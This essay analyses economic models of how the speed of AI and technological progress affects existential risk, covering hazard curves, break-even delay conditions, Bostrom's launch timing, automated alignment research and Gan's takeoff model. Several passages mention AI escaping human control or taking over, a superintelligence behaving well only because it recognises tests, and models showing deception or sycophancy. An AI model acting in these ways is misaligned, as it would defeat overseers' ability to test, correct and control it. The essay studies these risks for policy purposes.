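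Stopping progress altogether makes eventual catastrophe certain in this model, because the yearly risk then stays at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

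None of this gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. For that, the draft adds a planner who can give up consumption to buy safety:

consumption = A × x

λ = c × A^α × x^β

Here A is the most that society could consume with its technology, x is the share it keeps after paying for safety, and c is a constant. Lowering x could mean banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The exponent α sets how quickly technology raises the hazard, and β sets how much lowering x reduces it.

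With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same. But society could keep consumption at its old level and spend all the extra capacity on safety. That would halve x and cut the doubled hazard to a quarter, which is half its original level. Survival depends on being able to lower the hazard this way, which requires β to be larger than α.

Whether society makes the sacrifice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a parameter, γ. If γ is 1.5, doubling someone's consumption makes each further unit worth about a third as much to them. A rich society therefore loses little by giving up some consumption, and it has a more valuable future to protect. When γ is above 1, growing wealth eventually lowers the hazard fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. When γ is 1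 or less, a catastrophe is certain in the long run even with the best policy.

The resulting hazard rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution. The hazard can fall even if the planner doesn't care much about the distant future. In the paper's example, it does so with a planner who discounts the future by 2 percent a year.

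That example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year in 2024 and, by the model's formula, peaks at roughly 0.18 percent around 2049. The authors chose settings that put the peak near that date, so its timing isn't a prediction. The hazard eventually declines by only about 0.4 percent of its value each year, so much of the total risk comes after the peak. The probability of surviving indefinitely from 2024 is about 65 percent.

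If all technology suddenly jumped forward by 10 years in 2024, H would fall by about 0.011 and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. That is a small gain from a very large acceleration, in a model with favourable assumptions about policy.

The wealth effect has some historical support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020, a figure they think greatly understates the relevant spending. Three hundred years ago, hardly anyone thought humanity might destroy itself, and apparently no one was trying to prevent it. This shows that safety spending has grown with wealth, but not that it has kept up with the danger. They also cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that the present response is far from optimal.

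### When faster growth adds risk

The wealth-effect model includes only state risk. To include step risk, the draft makes the hazard also depend on the speed of progress, using the exponent ζ. In Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, each new technology carries its own chance of disaster. There ζ is 1, so the total risk depends only on the number of technologies, however quickly they are developed.

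In a model with only step risk, a permanent halt is the safest choice because society avoids the risk of all later steps. Slowing down doesn't reduce the total risk, since society still takes every step eventually.

Without any response from policymakers, faster progress adds step risk if ζ is above 1. With the best possible response, the threshold rises to

1 + β/(γ − 1)

once society has begun to pay for safety. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5, so the hazard would have to grow faster than the fifth power of speed before a brief acceleration added risk. The threshold rises because greater danger makes each sacrifice more worthwhile, and the planner responds by making more of them.

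That result depends on safety measures whose cost doesn't rise with the number of experiments they cover. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases is an example because it can catch a leak from any laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner present the calculation as a limited illustration, and they expect that in other plausible models faster progress would not lower step risk. For AI, safety work that applies to every system would fit their assumption better than tests that developers must repeat for each new model.

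State risk and step risk can also pull in opposite directions. Go back to the 20-year wait with H at 0.20, but suppose 0.15 of it is state risk and 0.05 comes from a hazard that rises with the square of speed. At m times the present speed, the total is

H = 0.15/m + 0.05 × m

| Speed compared with now | Wait | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 years | 0.325 | 27.7% |
| The same | 20 years | 0.200 | 18.1% |
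| 1.73 times | 11.5 years | 0.173 | 15.9% |
| Double | 10 years | 0.175 | 16.1% |
| Four times | 5 years | 0.238 | 21.1% |

The total is lowest at 1.73 times the present speed, the square root of 0.15/0.05. If the two amounts were swapped, the safest speed would be 0.58 times the present one, so developers could lower the total by slowing down. Adding a fixed risk per step would raise the total in every row but wouldn't change which speed is safest.

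This kind of trade-off is more prominent in the December 2025 version. In the 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked whether acceleration raises or lowers risk, and concluded that it typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or if acceleration itself is dangerous. In the later abstract, they ask which speed is safest. They now write that the risk-minimizing growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below this rate society doesn't have to choose between consumption and safety. According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest rate may be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. That rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

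The newer framing is easier to apply to AI because it allows for progress that is too fast as well as too slow, but it doesn't settle which describes AI now. In the 2024 draft's example, technology grows by 2 percent a year, while the compute needed for a given AI ability probably falls several-fold a year. These are different quantities, but a result that favours faster economic growth at 2 percent a year doesn't show that AI would be safer if it improved even faster than it does. Showing that would require an estimate of ζ, which describes how risk responds to speed, and nobody has measured it for AI.

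### When safeguards keep to the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The hazard is proportional to A × x, where A is risky technology and x is the share of the danger that safeguards fail to remove. Safeguards improve with the date alone:

x = 1/(1 + t)²

Technology grows as (1 + t)^k. If k is below 1, the total hazard over all future years is finite. If k is above 1, the total is infinite and survival is impossible.

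Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. With k at 0.5, it falls to about 0.01 percent after 20 years, and the total risk over all time is 2 percent. On the faster path, with k at 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but only to 0.22 percent after 20 years. The total risk is then 17 percent over the first century and 46 percent over the first thousand years, and it keeps climbing towards 100 percent because the hazard falls too slowly.

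AI driven by better algorithms resembles this case in some ways. A new training method can speed up AI without speeding up anything else, and developers can adopt it as soon as they have the code, while courts, treaties and safety standards take years. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to let a risky technology spread, notes that slower scaling allows more time for institutions, legal rules and technical fixes such as AI safety research or vaccines. It also suggests modelling harms as harder to mitigate as the technology's scale grows. Under that assumption, fast expansion would leave less time for safeguards and make each one harder to put in place.

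The resemblance is weaker where AI improves the safeguards too. A model that is better at finding software flaws can help defenders fix them, and researchers may need access to a capable model before they can learn to control one. Gan cites Amodei's argument that better models have made safety research much more productive in recent years, but doesn't think a regulator can rely on this. Governments may also react to what AI can do rather than to the date, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner does. If safeguards depend only on the level of technology, faster progress brings them forward as well, and the original argument holds.

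AI is probably somewhere between these cases, so the useful question is how much of the protection depends on the date. The 20-year example can show roughly where the balance lies. Suppose the rise from 0.1 to 1.9 percent already includes the effect of safeguards that improve with the date and lower the hazard at any given level of technology at a steady yearly rate. If AI arrives in 10 years, the world reaches each dangerous level earlier, when the safeguards are less developed:

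| Yearly reduction in hazard from safeguards tied to the date | Probability of catastrophe with a 10-year wait |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| 5% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 33.6% |

The 20-year wait carries an 18.1 percent risk in every row. Halving the wait therefore makes almost no difference to the risk if these safeguards lower the hazard by 10 percent a year, a rate that would halve the hazard in about seven years. If they lower it faster than that, the shorter wait is more dangerous.

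Ten percent a year is not extreme for a period in which governments are writing their first rules for advanced AI, so the counterexample matters well short of the point where survival becomes impossible. It is also a reason to treat algorithmic progress differently from general economic growth. Growth funds riskier technology, but it also funds better hospitals, laboratories and public services. A cheaper way to train AI improves these only if people use the AI to improve them.

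### Is the period of high risk temporary?

Many people who worry about existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of unusually high danger that will end if humanity survives it. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that they have mostly assumed this rather than shown it. If the yearly risk stays high, humanity will probably be destroyed later even if it survives this century, so surviving this century is worth much less than they suppose.

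The idea that wealth would end the danger comes from a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner. It found that faster growth raises risk at first but improves the odds of survival in the long run, unless larger economies are much more dangerous and the returns to research shrink quickly. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* reports that he considers this the best argument for a time of perils. He objects that the model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, such as methods for making pathogens, which would remain even if consumption fell.

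One answer to Thorstad's criticism is that knowledge does no damage until someone uses it, so it can make sense to tie risk to what a society builds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead changed the model in their 2024 draft so that the hazard rises with the level of technology itself, and they say this version is robust to the criticism.

It meets that objection, but the conclusion now requires β to be larger than α, which means that society can always lower the hazard by spending the proceeds of new technology on safety. The authors impose this condition because without it only the end of consumption could prevent a catastrophe. The condition is therefore necessary for survival, but that isn't evidence that it is true. A technology that let a few people kill everyone, with no affordable defence, would violate it. Someone who doubts that the danger is temporary can therefore accept all the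 mathematics and still not expect the hazard to fall.

Even if a permanently high hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually, faster progress can still do harm by bringing it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy when γ is below 1. For example, a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives humanity an expected 1,000 more years. If faster progress soon raised the hazard to 1 percent permanently, the expected time would drop to little more than 100 years. Anyone who cares about people alive today or in the next few centuries would count that as a large loss, even though the probability that humanity survives forever is zero in both cases.

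### Faster science and AI-driven growth

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Matt Clancy, 2023) weighs faster science against the dangers it may create. Clancy finds that standard economic models predict a shift in priorities from growth to safety over time, and that the data seem consistent with this. He also calls Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth counter-intuitive. Faster growth makes each year riskier, but it may mean fewer risky years before society is rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

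Data on ordinary safety may not apply to existential risk, because spending to prevent human extinction may rise more slowly with wealth than spending on ordinary safety does. People who buy a safer car get most of the benefit themselves, but when a country pays to prevent extinction, most of the benefit goes to other countries and future generations.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more pessimistic about growth, which can raise the hazard in their model. They study AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, and they include cases in which extinction comes immediately after such a system takes control and cases in which it comes long after. They also think full automation could push output growth towards 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption,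 growth of 25 percent a year raises it about 11 times as fast as growth of 2 percent. Unless something later lowers the hazard, faster growth only makes the catastrophe come sooner.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction from AI. If society can't reduce that chance to zero, it may do better not to build such AI. This result holds for realistic levels of risk aversion, and they can overturn it only by assuming that the well-being people get from consumption at any one time has no upper limit.

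An upper limit of this kind also makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's wealth effect strong enough for long-term survival, because in their model well-being has a limit exactly when γ is above 1. The same assumption therefore supports both arguments. As people get richer, they gain less from further growth, so they should be willing to spend more on safety, and they have less to gain from AI that would make them richer at some risk of extinction.

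## When does lost safety time outweigh the years of risk avoided?

Each extra year of waiting for advanced AI adds background hazard, but it also gives researchers another year to make the arrival safer. To compare the two effects, take the hazard rate λ and the arrival risk p(T), the chance that AI arriving after T years causes a catastrophe. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the arrival, so

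total risk = 1 − e^(−λT) × (1 − p(T))

If the hazard is 1 percent a year, the wait is 10 years and the arrival risk is 20 percent, the chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival is 0.905 × 0.8, or 72.4 percent, so the total risk is 27.6 percent.

Now suppose arrival slips by another year. A catastrophe during that year changes the final outcome only if the AI would have gone well, so the year costs λ × (1 − p). It gains whatever safety work takes off p. Delay therefore lowers total risk when

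yearly fall in p > λ × (1 − p)

Differentiating the total risk with respect to T gives the same condition. The factor e^(−λT) scales the risk added by lost safety time and the risk avoided equally, so it cancels.

If a background hazard of λ₁ a year continues after a successful arrival, a delay adds less risk. Over a fixed period, λ − λ₁ replaces λ in the condition.

### McAleese's break-even

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a figure between Ord's estimate of 10 percent, which takes into account serious safety efforts this century, and the 90 percent or more that McAleese thought likely without any alignment research (work on making AI share human aims). He also guessed that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by one percentage point, so the problem would take about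 50 years to solve. He concluded from these figures that AI should come sooner if other existential risks add more than about 1 percent a year.

The condition above gives 2 percent instead (0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02). At an arrival risk of 50 percent, half of the background catastrophes would strike worlds that AI was going to destroy anyway, and McAleese counts those against waiting. At his break-even point, if the other risks are 1 percent a year, waiting one year lowers the total risk from 50 to 49.5 percent, which still favours delay.

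The break-even rate falls as AI gets safer. It is 1.3 percent a year when the arrival risk is 25 percent, and it approaches 1 percent as the arrival risk approaches zero. The table shows the total risk for different waits if the arrival risk starts at 50 percent and falls by one point a year:

| Background hazard per year | No wait | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 50% | 40.5% | 26.7% | 4.4% |
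| 1% | 50% | 45.7% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| 1.5% | 50% | 48.4% | 48.5% | 52.8% |
| 2% | 50% | 50.9% | 54.5% | 63.2% |

At the rate implied by all of Ord's non-AI estimates together, shown in the first row, waiting the full 50 years is by far the safest choice. At 1.5 percent a year, the best wait is about 17 years, and at 2 percent any delay adds risk.

McAleese concludes that delay would clearly be wise if state risks were the only other danger, since a year of alignment research removes about 300 times as much risk as a year of state risks adds. He is less sure when he includes engineered pandemics and other new technologies, which he calculates carry about an 8 percent risk this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. He thinks AI arriving earlier might reduce total risk if the risk from these technologies is higher than the AI risk or rising, and that delay would reduce total risk if it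 is low or falling.

His own numbers favour delay more strongly than that. The decision depends on how much risk the next year of waiting adds, and 8 percent spread over a century is about 0.08 percent a year, far below the break-even rate of 2 percent. Delay would only break even if the whole 8 percent fell within about four years, or if alignment research progressed more than 20 times as slowly as he assumes.

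Slow progress is a real possibility, because the assumption that risk falls by one percentage point a year is the weakest part of the argument. McAleese accepts that researchers will solve the easier problems first, but guesses that this will be roughly offset as more researchers join the field and work on models increasingly similar to the first superintelligence. One reader objected that reducing risk from 2 percent to 1 percent should take much longer than reducing it from 50 to 49. McAleese also argues that the average rate is linear even if progress is uneven, but an average over 50 years doesn't show what the next year of research would achieve. He accepts that with diminishing returns, further delay would eventually add more risk than it removed.

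### When each year removes a fixed share of the risk

One simple way to include diminishing returns is to assume that safety work removes the same percentage of the remaining risk each year. A 10 percent cut takes an arrival risk of 50 percent down to 45, but an arrival risk of 2 percent only down to 1.8. If δ is the continuous rate of decline (about 0.105 for a 10 percent yearly cut), delay stops helping when

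p = λ / (λ + δ)

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, that is an arrival risk of just under 1 percent. An arrival risk of 50 percent would take about 38 years to fall to that level.

Binder used a model of this kind in 2021. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, which is the same break-even condition if safety means the chance of a good outcome. In this model, if the background hazard never falls below some positive level, launching eventually becomes worthwhile however dangerous the AI is, because never launching means certain extinction.

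The formula also shows why a government might launch too early from humanity's point of view. Suppose it fears a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war. By its own reckoning, it should launch once the arrival risk drops to about 9 percent, but humanity as a whole would be better off if it waited for 1 percent. Publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If it cut the arrival risk from 12 to 8 percent during a crisis, the government might launch instead of waiting for the crisis to pass.

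### If alignment and catastrophe can come in either order

These models treat safety as a quantity that improves smoothly. An entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy instead treats alignment as a problem that researchers solve on a particular date, which may come before or after a catastrophe.

The essay started from a well-known model by Joseph Carlsmith that multiplies the probabilities of several steps leading to disaster. That model has no dates, so nothing can interrupt the sequence. The essay added dates from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. In each of thousands of simulations, the outcome was whichever came first: an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe or a solution to alignment. Adding the dates lowered the estimated risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control by about a third, from 9.8 percent to 6.7 percent.

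Using only median dates would hide this effect. The survey's respondents disagreed widely, and in about a fifth of the answers alignment was solved before catastrophe. The median dates were the mid-2050s for catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment, so with the medians alone, alignment would always come too late.

The lower figure is only partly good news, because in some of the simulations a nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship came before AI. The model assumes that alignment is a single achievement that removes the whole danger, and that time is the main limit on reaching it, though money or expertise might matter more. The author, who had no special expertise in AI, acknowledged flaws in the survey.

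In the same model, delaying the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the AI risk, but after allowing for other catastrophes, each year of delay added only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. That is much less than McAleese's one point a year, and a somewhat higher background hazard could eliminate this gain.

### Counting the lives of people alive now

Bostrom reaches a very different conclusion because he counts ordinary deaths among the harms of waiting. He assumes people now alive have 40 years left on average, so their yearly chance of dying is about 2.5 percent. That is nearly 30 times the background hazard implied by Ord's non-AI estimates. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

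The simplest version of the choice is to launch now or never. With a probability x that everyone dies, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk x below about 97 percent if a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life. If it gave them only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

When waiting makes AI safer, the best policy is to launch once the arrival risk has fallen to

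p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the arrival risk declines. The next table starts from an arrival risk of 50 percent. It compares the waits this formula recommends with those that minimise existential risk at a background hazard of 0.09 percent a year:

| Yearly cut in arrival risk | Best wait, counting the life-years of people alive now | Best wait, counting only existential catastrophe |
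|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 180 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 66 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 39 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 22 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

If arrival risk falls by 10 percent each year, someone who counts the life-years of people alive now should launch when it reaches 19 percent, while someone who counts only existential catastrophe should wait until it is below 1 percent. Their preferred arrival dates are 30 years apart, even though they agree on every probability.

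In the middle column, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, as Bostrom points out. If progress is slow, people die while waiting for very little improvement, and if it is fast, the safety work is soon done. In his model, long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and progress is between these extremes.

He then adds several complications, which change the dates but not this pattern. Risk aversion moves the launch later, while a better quality of life after superintelligence moves it earlier. Valuing future years less than present ones usually favours waiting, because it reduces the value of a very long life, but it favours an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better.

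### The case for a short pause near the end

Safety research may go fastest after developers have built AGI but before they release it widely. Bostrom expects only moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers don't know how the first AGI will work and have to study weaker models. Once it exists, they can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, several years of slower progress, and very little after that.

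A pause is worthwhile only while safety work reduces the risk fast enough. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, at an arrival risk of 20 percent, safety work must cut the risk by more than about 9 percent a year to justify waiting. The threshold rises to 37 percent a year at an arrival risk of 5 percent, and to 91 percent a year at 1 percent. The best pause therefore usually lasts from a few months to a few years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some of his scenarios it even makes sense to speed up AGI development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

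This is the best argument in the paper for faster algorithmic progress, but it works only if someone pauses. A company that pauses alone will fall behind once it has used up its lead, which Bostrom puts at a few months at most. A government ban could last longer, but might push the work into military programmes or countries that take less care. AI might also advance dangerously fast after a pause if algorithms and chips kept improving during it.

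How long to wait also depends on what researchers find. In another version of the model, they test the system repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. Developers launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This policy does better than any launch date fixed in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

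None of these results account for future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves them for later work. But human extinction would also prevent all future lives, which is the main reason many people consider it worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

Even a little concern for future people changes the answer a lot. One online commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the arrival risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this assumption moves the launch from about 9 years away to about 20 and lowers the arrival risk from 19 percent to 6 percent.

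In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of perspective as well as to his results. He calls the restriction to one moral view a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can publish what reads as a case for hurrying and then say he was only working out what that view implies. Häggström also complains that the model measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

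Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others, arguing that old people who want delay for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who want speed for their grandparents' sake. But this argument covers only relatives and friends who are already alive. Häggström's other main objection is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

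Bostrom answered similar criticisms in online comments. He said the view could be one part of a more plausible mixture of moral views, so it was worth knowing what it implied, but he wasn't defending it as correct or as his overall opinion. He had examined the interests of future generations in earlier papers and had meant to do so in this one, but it was getting too long. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so an analysis centred on them would be even further from how societies make decisions.

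That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker defence of how the paper presents it. Governments may care little about the distant future and still care whether humanity has one. The abstract mentions the person-affecting stance and then says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which a reader could easily take as general advice.

Other commenters objected that the paper gives too little attention to ways of living longer without superintelligence. Bostrom tests a large fall in ordinary death rates and finds that it lengthens the best pause, sometimes greatly, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. In his replies, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in preserving people after death would be a reason to wait longer.

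### Does safety progress follow the calendar?

In the models so far, p falls with each year that passes. If p instead falls because AI gets better, a shorter wait reduces safety much less.

Suppose AI will arrive in 20 years, the arrival risk would be 50 percent if it arrived today, and safety work cuts that risk by 10 percent a year. The risk will be 6.1 percent when AI arrives. Now suppose better algorithms halve the wait. If safety progress depends only on time, researchers make half as much of it, and the arrival risk is 17.4 percent. If it depends only on better AI, they make as much progress in 10 years as they would have made in 20, and the risk stays at 6.1 percent. If half the progress comes from each, the risk is 10.3 percent.

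A shorter wait also removes 10 years of background hazard. If that hazard is 0.09 percent a year, removing it makes up for the lost safety work only if less than about 12 percent of safety progress depends on calendar time. So if Ord's estimates are roughly right, nearly all safety work would have to speed up along with AI for faster algorithms to reduce total risk. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, up to about 86 percent of safety progress could depend on calendar time before the lost work outweighed the risk avoided.

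There are good reasons to expect some safety research to become easier as AI advances. McAleese says that experiments become more relevant as models get closer to the first superintelligence, and that more capable models may understand instructions better. AI can also do some of the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether alignment could keep up with models that were already helping to build their successors. It presented a study in which Anthropic's AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

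### What automated alignment research has achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger test, which asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained a model, and used its benchmark scores to improve their next attempt. They also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

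The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. The best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to design a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20 percent. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't help.

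The comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage as researchers. They could try a method, see the score and try again, while each person had to propose a method without testing it. Some of the difference between 85 and 20 percent therefore comes from trial and error, though easy trial and error is also a strength of automated research. A fairer test would let people revise their methods too, and would compare costs.

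The choice of problems limits the result more. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could tell when they were succeeding. The paper's new title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reflects this by dropping "reliably" and adding "well-characterized". A model 4.7 times as large as the one the agents trained is also much closer to that model than to a superintelligence, which might behave well in tests because it recognised them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether automating alignment research brings aligned AI closer.

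*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no clear measure of success, and that people often can't check the work well. Even without trying to sabotage the work, AI agents could then produce convincing research with serious errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. This would be worse than failing to find a solution and knowing it, because developers would go ahead believing that their system was safe.

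Developers would apply the break-even condition using an estimate of p that was falling faster than p itself. Suppose the arrival risk starts at 50 percent and developers believe that automated research is cutting it by 20 percent a year, when the true figure is 5 percent. Following Bostrom's rule, they would launch after about seven years, thinking the risk was 10 percent when it was 34 percent.

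The August study is therefore good evidence that safety work on measurable failures can speed up as AI improves. It offers little evidence about problems that are hard to measure. If those problems make up half of the work and progress on them doesn't speed up, halving the wait in the 20-year example still raises the arrival risk from 6.1 to 10.3 percent. Faster AI research also reduces the gain from faster safety work. If automation doubles the speed of safety research but triples the speed at which AI improves, developers will have done a third less safety work by the time they reach each new level of ability than they would have without automation.

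## What do models of the takeoff period show?

The previous section's formulas treat the arrival of advanced AI as one event with one risk. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, spreads the risk over the takeoff period, which runs from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. In Gan's main scenario, that period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A year's delay, used well, cuts the risk to a few percent. But the main inputs are guesses, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to reproduce the guessed benefit of delay.

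### How the model works

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard rate is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. h(F) is the monthly state risk at that capability, which rises with F because a more capable model is better able to escape control. k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the speed of progress gives the step risk per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk by the same proportion.

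At the end of a full-speed takeoff, state risk and step risk would each be 2.82 a month without safety work, or 5.64 together. But 18 months of safety research would have raised S to 1.55 by then, cutting the combined hazard to about a fifth, or 1.20 a month. A whole month at that rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

In the model, the developer's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Better models also speed up research, which by the end is ten times as fast for the same compute. As a result, the developer takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and 3 months to cover the second.

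### Where the numbers come from

The 18-month and 75 percent figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post about regulating AI development in the United States. The project wrote that it was "highly uncertain" about takeoff speed and how difficult alignment is, and offered the figures "for the sake of example", as conclusions that outside risk assessors might reach. In the same example, the risk falls to around 40 percent if the government limits how much risk each company may take, while American companies stay ahead of China.

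The post followed a longer essay from July, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The essay argues that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and that they have no adequate plan for controlling it. The project doesn't expect the leading company to be far ahead or to slow down alone. It also thinks even a controllable superintelligence would give a tiny group overwhelming power. It therefore recommends an international agreement under which companies publish their AI research and many of them advance slowly together.

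In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) presented the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Semafor's *View* called its politics unrealistic and compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put self-interest aside.

A ten-year delay would also expose the world to ten more years of other dangers. At the rate implied by Ord's non-AI estimates, that adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk, which is small compared with the 35-point reduction if a slowdown could really take the AI risk from 75 to 40 percent.

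Other estimates of the AI risk are much lower. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. These forecasters weren't asked about an 18-month takeoff at full speed, which many of them would presumably consider more dangerous than the average case.

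### A twelve-month pause

Suppose the developer pauses capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period and continues its usual safety research, then follows the path it would have followed anyway. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. After 12 months, about 36 percent of it is left, so the cumulative hazard still to come falls from 1.386, the equivalent of a 75 percent risk, to 0.493.
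2. The existing model stays in use during the pause. Its hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as safety knowledge grows, which adds 0.018 over the year.
3. The total is 0.511, which is a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

This agrees with the AI Futures Project's 40 percent only because Gan derived the 8.3 percent a month from that figure. If the project had guessed 60 percent, the result would have been 3.6 percent a month, and a guess of 20 percent would have given 14.5 percent. The calculation is therefore not evidence that a pause would work. Gan also assumed that the 40 percent, which the project gave for a system of risk assessments, applied to a 12-month pause in which the developer's compute did not grow.

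### The value of a month

As in the previous section's break-even condition, delay lowers the risk only if it removes more hazard than it adds. Gan calls the monthly difference the value of a month:

value = m × A − w

A is the total hazard still ahead, m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, and w is the monthly hazard of pausing with the current model. At the start of the scenario, the value of pausing for a month is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so the pause removes far more hazard than it adds. The value falls as the models become more dangerous and less of the hazard lies ahead, and after month 15.9 pausing adds more hazard than it removes.

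If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a month's delay only adds exposure. In one of Gan's examples, a rule cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which stretches the takeoff period to 30 months. With no safety learning, this raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), finds that without safety learning, slowing research in the scenario adds risk regardless of the share of compute that research starts with.

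An early pause can be an exception, because compute keeps growing while the developer waits. If the developer then puts its usual share of compute into research, it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability from 75 to 70 percent even if nobody learns anything about safety. But if step risk rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could add risk.

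The same trade-off determines how faster algorithms would affect the risk. If they halved the time to reach every level of capability, the takeoff period would last 9 months. Under Gan's equations, the probability of catastrophe would then rise from 75 to about 87 percent, because the developer would reach each level with half as much safety knowledge. But if safety research sped up as much as capability research, the risk would fall to about 65 percent, because the world would spend half as long exposed to each model. The risk would also be about 65 percent if safety research achieved nothing at either speed.

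How the developer uses the extra time also makes a large difference. Each row of this table delays the end of the takeoff period by a year and assumes the 8.3 percent rate:

| Use of the year | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Slower capability research throughout, usual safety share | 47% |
| Pause at the start, usual safety share | 40% |
| Pause at the start, capability compute moved to safety | 15% |
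| Pause at the start, all compute moved to safety | 9% |
| The same pause, with spare compute also going to safety afterwards | 2% |

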